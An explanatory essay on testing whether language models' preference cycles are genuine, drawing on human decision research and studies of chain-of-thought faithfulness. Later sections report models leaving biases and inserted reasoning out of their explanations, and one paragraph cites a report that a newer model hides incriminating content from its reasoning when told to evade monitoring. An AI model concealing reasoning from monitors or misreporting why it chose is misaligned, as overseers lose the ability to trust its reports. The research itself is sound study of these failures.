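The model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But A covers two outcomes, one with an outbreak and one without, and the model ranks the resulting four outcomes consistently. If the prompt specified that neither country had an outbreak, the model would choose A over C, and the cycle would disappear. The mechanism is much the same as in Müller-Trede and colleagues' work on shoppers, except that the guess is about a disease rather than a quality rating.

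Researchers could look for such assumptions by asking the model about them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for both its decision and its probabilities for the relevant unknowns. They then work out which utilities would best explain its decisions, given those probabilities. The same method could be used to test the malaria example. If the model assigns a much higher probability to an American outbreak when the alternative is Nigerian malaria than when it is American heart attacks, its assumption does change from pair to pair. But the reported probability may not be the one that influenced the model's choice, so researchers would still need to change the assumption and see whether the choice changes.

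### Adding details to the options

Another approach is to describe the options more fully, so that the model has less to assume. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested eight models on trade-offs involving outcomes such as fewer computer chips, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion and time for leisure. A shutdown, for example, could last an hour or forever, and a model might assume a different length depending on whether the alternative is deletion or less leisure. Stating the length in every question would prevent this.

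*Do LLMs have stable preferences* varies the number of tasks in each option. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose either between two single tasks or between two sequences of two tasks, drawn from a set of twelve. Their ratings of the tasks had the same signs but sometimes differed substantially in size. A useful extension would be to add the same second task to both options. If this changed the choice, the value of the original task would have to depend on what came with it.

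Market researchers often use a more systematic method called conjoint analysis. They describe every option with the same list of attributes, vary the attributes independently, and estimate how much each one affects the choice. A model has fewer details to fill in when every option comes with a complete list. But the estimates show only how the model responds to attributes the question mentions, not what it assumes about attributes the question leaves out.

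### Ladders of better and better outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, is the most detailed study that varies one attribute at a time. It takes outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and adds three worse and three better versions of each, written by Claude Opus 4.6, to form seven-step "ladders". One ladder starts with a human feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes and ends with the most intense happiness of that person's life, with the original outcome, that a human is happy for ten minutes, in the middle.

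Ajayi and colleagues kept 100 ladders and compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives. The models answered each question 20 times, ten in each order, at temperature 0. A model that prefers more happiness to less should choose the happiness at least as often when the level rises and the alternative stays the same. They call the seven results for one ladder and one alternative monotonic if the results never fall from one step to the next.

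On average, only 59.5% of results were monotonic across 16 configurations. There are 16 because several models were tested both with and without reasoning first.

| Model | Monotonic without reasoning | Monotonic with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
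| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped five of these six models, GPT-5.4 Nano the most. The larger GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini in both conditions, so a bigger model wasn't always more consistent. GLM-4.5 Base, which has had no training beyond predicting text, scored lowest at 10.1%.

The test is strict, because a single fall anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If falls were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a fall at about one step in twelve would produce an average as low as 59.5%.

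The score can also be too high. A model that ignores the ladder and always chooses the alternative has a perfectly flat result, which counts as monotonic. This may have raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which had the highest score but the smallest proportion of results with a significant upward trend, at 58.0%.

### Why a fall is not always a cycle

The slides for *Incoherent Values?* describe any fall as a preference cycle, in which the model prefers the higher step to the lower one, the lower step to the alternative, and the alternative to the higher step. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, which supports the first preference. But a fall doesn't imply the other two preferences.

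| Lower step chosen over the alternative | Higher step chosen over the alternative | Is there a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | No, both steps beat the alternative |
| 55% | 45% | Yes |
| 30% | 20% | No, both steps lose to the alternative |

If the model prefers the higher step in a direct comparison, all three rows violate strong stochastic transitivity. Only the middle row violates weak stochastic transitivity, because it is the only one where the model's majority choice changes from the ladder to the alternative. So 59.5% isn't an estimate of how often the models' preferences were free of cycles. Ajayi and colleagues define one measure of how often a result crosses 50% more than once and another of whether sampling error could explain a fall, but their tables include neither.

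Ajayi and colleagues report that the models usually made the same choice nearly every time, which would mean that many of the falls were large enough to cross 50%. However, this consistency may be due to the temperature. When a model answers without reasoning at temperature 0, a tiny change in its scores can turn a choice it almost always makes into one it almost never makes. The cycle would be real in that the majority choices form a circle, but the preferences behind it could be extremely weak.

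A fall in how often a model chooses an option over the same alternative, when the option moves to a higher step of happiness, is a useful test of mixtures of orderings. If the model always chooses more happiness over less, every ordering in the mixture must put the higher step above the lower one. Any ordering that puts the lower step above the alternative then puts the higher step above it too, so the rate cannot fall. If the model chooses the higher step over the lower one 97% of the time, the triangle inequality allows a fall of at most three percentage points.

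This casts doubt on the slides' explanation of GLM-4.5 Base, which treats the model's low score as strong support for the view that such a model is a combination of many possible characters. If all the characters prefer more happiness to less, combining them can't cause a fall. Some characters might prefer less, and direct comparisons of the steps would help to show whether they do, but the paper has no such results for this model.

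### Could unstated features explain the falls?

In the slides' example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compares steps of the happiness ladder with saving one alligator. It chooses the top step over the alligator less often than it chooses the step below, and the original outcome less often than the milder happiness just below it.

The top step describes happiness so intense that it causes involuntary laughter or tears, and a model might assume that the person has taken a drug. If it assumed this every time, it should also prefer the step below when it compares the two directly, but models rarely did. The assumption can therefore explain a fall only if it is stronger when the alternative is an alligator. That is possible, because when the two levels of happiness appear together, the obvious question is which is greater, while next to an alligator the top step may just seem strange.

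The fall at the original outcome may be due more to wording. The original is seven words long, while the step below it has 22 and specifies how mild the happiness is. "A human is happy" leaves the level of happiness open, so the model may read a different level into it in different pairs.

Ajayi and colleagues tried to ensure that each ladder varied only one property. They asked GPT-5.5 to argue for and against each step, and then to judge whether anything else had changed. A ladder passed only if every step received at least nine favourable verdicts out of ten. Of the 146 ladders tested, nine passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Because the researchers kept inconclusive ladders, at least 91 of the final 100 may contain other differences that affect the models' choices.

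The models did worst on ladders about religion and personal freedom, and best on those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models have learned from texts with conflicting views on religion and freedom. Unstated features read into the options would explain the difference just as well, because a change in religious practice or personal freedom has many possible consequences. But there was only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so the difference may just reflect those particular ladders.

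Pair-dependent valuation could also explain the falls. A model may compare two levels of happiness by intensity, but use a different standard to compare happiness with an alligator's life. If stating that the person is healthy and hasn't taken any drugs removed the fall at the top step, an unstated feature would be the better explanation. The study didn't test this.

### How to test one cycle

A test of this kind needs a cycle, a suspected feature, and a prediction made in advance about which choice will change. The procedure below combines the reversed orders and varied wordings from the studies on format, the variation of one property in the MINT ladders, and the requirement from the philosophical debate that changing a feature must make a difference. None of the studies described here used the whole procedure.

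The cycle that Chawla and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b is a convenient example because anyone can download the model. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, it chooses to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The suspected unstated feature is how many years each person has left to live. Perhaps this affects the model's choice between the old woman and the athlete, but not its choice between her and the executive. This is only a guess, but it predicts that if the old woman and the athlete had equally long to live, the model would hit the athlete instead of her, and its other two choices wouldn't change.

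The researcher asks about all three pairs in four versions:

- **Original:** the questions as they are.
- **Equal years:** the same questions with the sentence "Both people would otherwise live for another fifteen years."
- **Own years:** the athlete would live for another 50 years, the executive for 35 and the old woman for 10, with the same numbers in every question.
- **Irrelevant sentence:** the original questions with the sentence "Both people would otherwise get home at about six."

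The irrelevant sentence has the same number of words as the one about equal years, and a similar structure. If both sentences remove the cycle, the information about years isn't the reason, and any extra sentence might have had the same effect. The critic's rerun of the country comparison had no such control.

The version that states each person's own years is necessary because making the years equal could also remove a genuine cycle. Suppose the model uses the same rough estimate of how long each person has left in every pair, but ignores differences of less than 30 years, as in a lexicographic semiorder. It would ignore the 15 years between the athlete and the executive and the 25 between the executive and the old woman, but not the 40 between the old woman and the athlete. Stating each person's own years would leave the resulting cycle in place, while making the years equal would remove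 it, even though the model's estimates hadn't changed from pair to pair.

| Explanation | New orders, labels and wordings | Equal years | Own years | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the question | cycle changes or disappears | no more effect than the irrelevant sentence | no more effect than the irrelevant sentence | may change the cycle |
| One ranking with random errors | no cycle in a large new sample | no cycle | no cycle | no cycle |
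| Mixture of orderings | cycle can remain, but the three shares add up to at most 2 | any pair may change if the orderings treat age differently | shares may change, but still add up to at most 2 | no change |
| Unstated feature | cycle remains | only the choice between the old woman and the athlete reverses, so the cycle disappears | cycle disappears | cycle remains |
| Pair-dependent valuation | cycle remains | cycle remains unless it depends on years left | cycle remains | cycle remains |

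If equal years have the predicted effect, the next step is to vary the feature alone. The researcher keeps the athlete's remaining years at 50 and raises the old woman's from 10 to 30 and then to 50. If the number of years matters, the model should choose to hit her less and less often. That result would show that the model can use the feature, but not that it did so in the original question. The reversal when the years are equal is the evidence that it did.

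The added sentence can lead the model to make new assumptions. An athlete with only 15 years to live may sound seriously ill, so it would be sensible to repeat the test with 10 and 25 years. If the cycle persists, that is evidence only against this feature as the explanation, since the model might have assumed something else, such as who has children. Asking the model for its reasons may suggest other features to test, even if those reasons are inaccurate.

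### How many answers does the test need?

The number of answers depends mainly on how strong the preferences are. These figures assume a two-sided test at the 5% level:

| True share for the favoured option | Answers per pair for an 80% chance of detecting one majority | Answers per pair for an 80% chance of detecting all three |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | about 2,200 | about 3,250 |
| 70% | about 50 | about 70 |

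A cycle requires three majorities, so the last column matters more. If the chance of detecting each majority separately is 80%, the chance of detecting all three is about 51%. With 900 answers per pair, the chance of detecting a single 53% majority is about 44%.

Other parts of the test need different numbers of answers. Three shares of 70% add up to 2.1, which is above the limit for a mixture of orderings, but having an 80% chance of showing this takes roughly 500 answers per pair. Detecting that an added sentence has reduced a share from 70% to 50% takes about 93 answers in each version, and detecting a fall from 53% to 50% takes about 4,400.

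The researcher should directly test the difference in share between the original version and the version with equal years, and check that it is larger than the difference the irrelevant sentence makes. Finding a significant majority in the original version and none in the other isn't enough, because the share might have fallen only slightly, from just above the threshold for significance to just below it.

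### Why one wording is not enough

Repeating a question thousands of times gives a very precise answer to that exact question. It doesn't show what the model would choose if the question were phrased differently. If W wordings each receive n answers, the variance of the average share is approximately

τ²/W + p(1 − p)/(Wn),

where p is the average share and τ is the standard deviation of the true share from one wording to another. More answers per wording reduce only the second term.

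Suppose τ is 10 percentage points and p is close to 50%. With 2,200 answers to a single wording, the standard error is about 10 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. Splitting the same number of answers evenly among 22 wordings reduces the standard error to 2.4 points. To detect a 53% majority 80% of the time with this much variation, a researcher would need nearly 90 wordings, however many answers each one received.

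If a model's scores are public, researchers can read the probabilities directly from them and avoid sampling error, but the result still applies to only one wording.

All four versions of the test also need to use the same wordings. If one phrasing makes the model more likely to hit the athlete, it will usually do so with or without the added sentence, and much of its effect will cancel out when the researcher compares the versions. With 20 wordings and five answers to each, testing three pairs in four versions requires 1,200 answers. That should be enough to detect a cycle with majorities of about 70%, but far too few to detect one as weak as Ensign's.

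## Do people know why they chose as they did?

A researcher testing for an unstated feature needs some idea of what it might be, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the person who made the choice. Psychologists studying intransitive preferences have done this since the 1960s. Some participants could describe quite accurately how they chose between two options, but hardly any noticed that their choices formed a cycle.

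### What Tversky's participants said

Tversky interviewed his participants after the five-week experiment with gambles. Participant 4 said there was only a small difference between neighbouring gambles, so he picked the higher payoff, but a big difference between a and e or b and e, so he picked the higher probability. Tversky considered this a good description of the participant's choices. On average, participant 4 chose the higher payoff 68% of the time between neighbours, 40% when the gambles were two steps apart, 15% at three steps and 5% at four.

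His account contains information that the percentages don't. The expected value of these gambles rises with the chance of winning, so someone who chooses e over a could be going by either. Participant 4 said he went by the chance of winning. He also described one rule for all the pairs, whereas a person with a mixture of orderings might say that he cared more about money on some days and more about winning on others. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether he used one rule or had a mixture of orderings, because he wasn't one of those who clearly violated the triangle inequalities in Regenwetter and colleagues' reanalysis.

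But the rule is incomplete. He didn't say how he chose between gambles two steps apart, where he was close to undecided. His percentages also fell gradually, which a fixed threshold wouldn't explain.

When Tversky asked whether choosing like this might lead to intransitive preferences, participant 4 said he didn't think so, but wasn't sure. He knew his rule but hadn't worked out what followed from it. The participants also weren't sure whether any pair had come up more than once, so their confidence that their choices were transitive can't have come from remembering all their answers.

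Tversky got similar reactions in a second experiment, in which students chose between imaginary college applicants, each scored on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told the students that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which gave them a good reason to ignore small differences. Fifteen students took part in the main session, and about 31% of their triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% that Tversky expected under weak stochastic transitivity.

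None of the 15 realized that their preferences were intransitive. A few denied it emphatically and asked to see the record. One student, confronted with his own cycles, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the lexicographic semiorder to him, he called it a reasonable way to choose and said he had probably made some decisions that way. His agreement is weaker evidence than participant 4's account, because Tversky had just suggested the rule to him.

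Tversky's explanation is that people are reluctant to admit breaking transitivity because they regard it as a matter of logic, and that everyday decisions rarely expose a cycle. He describes a man who sets out to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which raises the price to $2,167, a difference that seems negligible. A radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 seem negligible too. Eventually the car costs $2,593, and the buyer may decide that he would rather have the simplest one than spend another $504. The buyer has a sensible reason at each step, and he won't notice the cycle unless he looks back at the simplest car. If he does notice, he can say that he changed his mind about the accessories.

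Pointing out a cycle can also change the preferences. Tversky cites a 1965 study by MacCrimmon in which people tended to revise their choices to make them transitive once they saw the inconsistency. An interviewer should therefore ask for reasons before mentioning the cycle.

People can be content with inconsistent answers even when asked about them directly. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic give a transcript of an interview with a male student, which Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* dates to May 1968. Bet A offered an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B offered a 35/36 chance of winning 400 and otherwise lost 100. The student chose B over A three times, but bid 500, 650 and 550 points for A and only 400 each time for B. If his bids reflect what the bets were worth to him, he preferred B to A, A to 450 points, and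 450 points to B, which is a cycle. Lichtenstein began by asking whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, and he said yes.

### Thinking aloud

Montgomery (1977), in *A Study of Intransitive Preferences using a Think Aloud Procedure*, had people talk while they chose instead of interviewing them afterwards. According to Ranyard and colleagues, who include Montgomery, twenty-one Swedish students took Tversky's screening test, with payoffs of 40 to 50 kronor. Seven passed, and five of them took part in the main study, choosing from each pair ten times in a single session. All five had majority cycles, and a later analysis with Bayes factors found strong evidence against transitivity for each.

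The participant who said the fall in the chance of winning didn't match the rise in the payoff was comparing the sizes of two differences, as someone adding up advantages would. Participant 4 in Tversky's study described something much closer to the lexicographic semiorder. Their spoken reasons helped distinguish two ways of choosing that can produce the same cycles.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon explain why the timing of a report matters. People can say what they are thinking while they work on a task, and doing so mostly just slows them down. If they report afterwards, they have to remember their thoughts and may fill gaps by guessing. If they are asked to explain themselves, they may look for reasons they wouldn't otherwise have considered. Montgomery's participant used the word "because", so even this remark could be partly a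 justification.

Thinking aloud also can't reveal an influence that a person isn't aware of. If someone tends to favor whichever gamble is on the left without realizing it, the recording will contain only remarks about chances and payoffs.

Reports given afterwards can still be informative. In another experiment from 1977, Ranyard showed eight British students Tversky's gambles with the chances of winning written as numbers instead of shown as the black part of a disc. The students chose from each pair eight times and then explained how they had chosen. Two spontaneously said that they switched between probability and payoff depending on the difference in probability. Ranyard counted how many choices each student would have to change to become transitive, and the number was significantly higher for these two than for the other six. The group was tiny, but the students' reports matched a pattern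 in their choices that they hadn't been asked about. However, they could have worked out the rule by noticing what they kept choosing, as an onlooker could have.

### Convincing reasons for the wrong cause

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little direct access to the causes of their choices. They claimed that when people are asked for a reason, they use a theory of what usually causes such choices, and are right when the theory happens to be right.

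In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have had any effect. So a person's denial of position bias is very poor evidence against it, and a much better test is to swap the options and see whether the choice changes.

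The shoppers' reasons may still have been partly true. If they looked at the stockings from left to right, the last pair may really have seemed softer or better made. They would then have described their impression correctly but been mistaken about its cause.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made, so the reasons people gave could not have caused their actual choices. The 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in about 13% of these trials. Including swaps that participants only later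 claimed to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%.

People who didn't notice the switch usually explained the choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned details found only in the substituted photograph, such as earrings, which can't have been the reason for choosing the other one. The researchers called this choice blindness. They also found no clear differences in specificity, emotion or certainty between these explanations and the ones people gave when the photographs hadn't been switched. We therefore can't tell from how convincing a reason sounds whether it influenced the choice.

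The experiment shows that people can invent reasons for a choice that are as convincing as reasons based on a true memory of it, but not how often they do. Participants in the switched trials had false evidence about what they had chosen and no obvious reason to suspect a trick. Someone explaining a real choice may remember something true about it.

In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer helped the participant recall the moment of choosing in detail. Participants detected 80% of the switches with this help and about a third without it. Good questioning can evidently recover a lot that people don't report by themselves. But to detect a switch, a participant only has to remember which face she chose, and she could remember that perfectly and still be wrong about why she chose it.

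A reason that mentions an unstated feature may also be a result of the preference it is meant to explain. *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* finds that buyers tend to interpret missing information in favor of the option that is better on the attribute they can compare. Suppose a buyer prefers a phone for its camera and then assumes that its battery must be good too. If she later mentions the battery as a reason, she is honestly reporting a belief she held, but she formed that belief because she already preferred the phone.

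### When people describe their choices accurately

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that earlier research underestimated how well people know their own choice processes. Much of it assumed that everyone weighs every attribute and adds up the results. In their experiments, only 40% of participants chose that way, and the rest used shortcuts. Someone who truthfully reported a shortcut could have looked inaccurate in the older studies because the researchers had fitted the wrong model.

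Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, with nine attributes for each option. For the films, they knew they would have to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. After choosing, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts. The researchers estimated the weights and the use of shortcuts from the choices, then compared these estimates with the participants' reports.

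| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Participants who reported the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute and could get a perfect score just by naming it. The second row excludes them, and the correlations are still high.

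To test whether people were just inferring their weights from their own choices, the researchers showed each participant's choices to an observer. Observers earned more money for more accurate answers and participants did not, but the observers' correlations were still lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own choices that others can't infer from seeing them. This could be introspection or a well-founded belief about their own tastes that they held before the experiment.

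The correlation in the studies of homes surprised decision scientists. A group of 147 predicted 0.44 on average, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. But their average prediction for the share of people who would report the whole method correctly, 36%, was almost exactly right.

That last figure matters more for research on cycles. Constant weights can't produce a cycle, so cycles depend on whether the person switches attributes, ignores small differences or discounts the weaker value, all of which are parts of the method. People got the method right in 35% to 47% of cases, much better than the 17% expected by chance, but most still got some part of it wrong.

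There are other reasons for caution. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which few people do when making everyday choices such as what to have for lunch. The reports also covered 100 choices together, so they don't show that anyone could explain one particular choice. Accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and a questionnaire about self-reflection and insight didn't predict who would be accurate, so researchers can't rely on the people who feel they know themselves well.

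### Using a reason as a hypothesis

A person's explanation of their choice is a good source of hypotheses, even when it is doubtful evidence of why they made it. A researcher can test whether the feature they mentioned affected the choice, regardless of whether they remembered it, guessed it or made it up.

Participant 4 said he went by the chance of winning when the difference was large. To test this, we could offer him a choice between a 7/24 chance of $10 and an 11/24 chance of $4. The first has the higher expected value, about $2.92 against $1.83, but he would take the second if he followed his rule. If he took the first, the rule would be wrong or at least incomplete, even though it described his choices in the experiment well.

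### Why every pair can have a good reason

In Baumann's example, Fred chose spaghetti over pizza, saltimbocca over spaghetti, and pizza over saltimbocca. Suppose another customer, Ann, has no method like Fred's and, without realizing it, orders whichever dish the waiter mentions last. He offers her pizza or spaghetti, then spaghetti or saltimbocca, then saltimbocca or pizza, and she makes the same three choices as Fred. Ann shares Fred's tastes in food, so when someone asks why she ordered a dish, she looks for an advantage of that dish.

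| Choice | Reason that Fred and Ann both give | Reason available for the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | it tastes better | pizza is $2 cheaper |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | it tastes better | spaghetti is $2 cheaper |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | it is $4 cheaper | saltimbocca tastes much better |

Fred's reasons are true and Ann's are rationalizations, but both use the same words because each dish has only one advantage over the other. Once we know which dish someone chose, we can predict the reason they will give. If Fred and Ann were both certain to give these answers, the answers are no evidence of which of the two we are talking to.

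If Ann honestly compares the options attribute by attribute, we should expect her reason to change from taste to price, since a different attribute decides the last pair. The change therefore need not mean that she is making excuses. If she said "it tastes better" about all three choices, she would be contradicting herself, because no consistent order of taste fits a cycle.

We can tell Ann and Fred apart by changing the choices they're given. If the waiter reverses the order of the dishes, Ann's choices reverse and Fred's don't. If the restaurant cuts the price of saltimbocca to $4, Fred should prefer it to pizza, because a $2 difference hardly matters to him, but Ann will still order whichever dish comes last.

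We could also ask for a rule that covers more than one pair. Fred can say that he ignores a difference of $2 but not one of $4. Ann could invent the same rule after looking at her three orders, so its fitting them doesn't show that she followed it. But if she had also made ten other choices, with the waiter randomly switching which option he named first, her rule would have a one-in-two chance of predicting each choice and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of predicting all ten.

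The researcher should collect those ten choices before asking for the rule, since people who have just announced a rule may start to follow it. Fred might still have discovered his rule by noticing what he tends to order, which would matter in a study of introspection. But if the rule correctly predicts choices he hasn't been asked to explain, it is useful evidence about his cycle however he came to know it.

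## Are a model's stated reasons evidence of why it chose?

A language model can find a good reason for almost any choice, so a convincing reason is weak evidence of why the model chose as it did. Similarly, a diner who always orders the dish the waiter mentioned last might still give a good reason for each order. Some reasons are better evidence than others, depending largely on when the model gives them. It may write out its reasoning before choosing, explain a choice afterwards, or report in general what it weighs in choices of a certain kind.

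A reason is faithful if it names a factor that influenced the choice. A faithful reason can leave out other factors, and it can be false about the options. For example, if a model picks the older of two films because it mistakes that film for the newer one, "it is newer" is a faithful reason even though it is false.

### Where the reasons come from

If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can change it. But the reasoning needn't mention everything that affects the answer. A bias towards the second option could influence every sentence of the reasoning and the final choice without being mentioned.

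An explanation that comes after the choice can't have caused it. The model has the text of the conversation, including the letter it chose, and continues it with something that fits. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) demonstrates this with a guessing game. Shkolnikov told two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point the transcript was identical in every run, so a model couldn't have settled on different options in different runs. When he then asked which option it had chosen, the answers varied across all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on that option.

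Shkolnikov also picked an option at random and left it in the conversation as the model's choice. The model's later answers followed that option in about 99% of cases, and its explanations supported it. The models could repeat a reason when the prompt had supplied one along with a choice, but they also produced reasons for choices that had been made at random.

This matters most for weak preferences. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 53% and B 47%, and the draw selects A. Just before the draw, the model was in the same state as in the runs where the draw selected B. A reason can therefore explain at most why A had a probability of 53% instead of 50%, not why the model chose A in this run.

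A model can still, in principle, explain its choice accurately. In the same conversation, it can use the original options again, and whatever made it favour A should still have an effect. But if a researcher starts a new conversation and writes only that the model preferred A to B, the model no longer has the original wording, order or labels. Pasting in the old transcript restores them, but if someone has changed the recorded answer from A to B, the model has no separate memory of its choice to check the transcript against.

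Asking the model about its preferences in general avoids some of these problems. A researcher might ask how much weight it gives to ceiling height when choosing a flat, in a conversation that contains no earlier choice for it to justify. The accuracy of the answer then depends on what the model learned in training about its own tendencies.

### Influences missing from the reasoning

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by planting an influence on its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues published one of the first such studies in 2023. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) report in *Walk the Talk?* that Turpin's team gave models ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence that made one person a slightly more plausible answer. The models could cite this evidence to justify answers that depended on social bias. Chen and colleagues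 reported a similar problem in newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

Models trained to reason at length may report their reasons more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without this training. But the comparison used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

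A researcher who reads only a model's final answer may also miss an influence that its private thinking would reveal. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the private thinking of openly available reasoning models with their answers to prompts that contain a hint. The two diverged in 38.7% of cases when the hint appealed to the user's opinion, and in 72.2% for the type of hint with the highest rate. There was no sign that longer thinking made them agree more often.

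A model's later explanation of its answer can leave out reasoning that caused the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' thinking, such as a note to avoid mentioning Lincoln, and the insertions reliably changed the answers. When asked about the change, the models rarely acknowledged the inserted reasoning, especially if it was extreme. Qwen3-235B acknowledged it in only 17.9% of the extreme cases. The models' explanations in this experiment were therefore a poor guide to what had caused their answers.

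Written reasoning could also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and a model has much less reason to hide anything when it makes an ordinary choice between two options.

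### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 models without planting any hints. They asked each model to compare two things, such as the locations of two places or the release dates of two films, and then asked the same question with the two things swapped. The models reasoned step by step before answering Yes or No. In each of the 4,834 pairs of questions, the correct answer was Yes to one and No to the other. Each model answered every question ten times.

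In one example, Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It said no in 198 of 200 answers. In the one they print, it argued that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. By the same argument, it should have said yes when they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it said no in 126 of 200 answers. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and each argument looks reasonable if you read it without the other.

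Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On questions of that type, the model leaned towards Yes or towards No by at least five points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against this tendency.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
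| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

These rates come from the 2026 revision. Earlier versions reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, but the rates fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. All six models are now old, and the best of them already had very few unfaithful pairs.

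Much like position bias, a tendency to say yes favours one answer whatever the options are, and the model then argues for that answer in its reasoning. But Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the two wordings may instead lead the model to recall different facts. In about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the facts changed but the type of argument didn't. For example, a model might give the same film two different release dates. If it really recalled the wrong date and relied on it, the date was a faithful reason, even though it was false.

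The researchers think the tendency often came first, for two reasons. The factual errors usually supported the answer the model already leaned towards, and the researchers could partly detect this tendency in the model's internal activity before it began to reason. They call this evidence preliminary.

Contradictions like these are harder to find in preferences, because no one can look up whether a party is a better topic than a problem, as they could a release date. A model that makes opposite choices when the order of the options is reversed may give a true argument for each, as Ann did.

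### Changing one thing at a time

Matton and colleagues measured the influence of each part of a question and compared it with what the model mentioned. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 decides which of two applicants is better qualified to be a nurse. One is an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other is a 26-year-old woman who likes helping people and is good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the younger applicant 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time.

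None of the explanations mentioned gender. One explanation from the first version was that only the younger applicant had problem-solving skills. One from the second was that the older applicant's age and experience might be an advantage. Both reasons refer to real differences between the applicants, but a reader could not tell from either that gender had such a large effect.

For the full study, they used a second language model to list the concepts in each question, such as the people's wealth or what they were doing, and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept C on the answers to question x is

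CE(x, C) = the average, over the rewritten versions x′, of D( P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if changing the concept makes no difference to the answers. They also calculated how often the explanations implied that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures across the concepts in a question, so a model scores highly if it mostly mentions the concepts that affect its answers.

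| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions designed to reveal social bias | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Each score is based on 30 questions, with 50 answers to every version. The uncertainty is large. GPT-3.5's score of 0.75, for example, has a 90% interval from 0.42 to 1.00, so the table doesn't establish which model was the most faithful.

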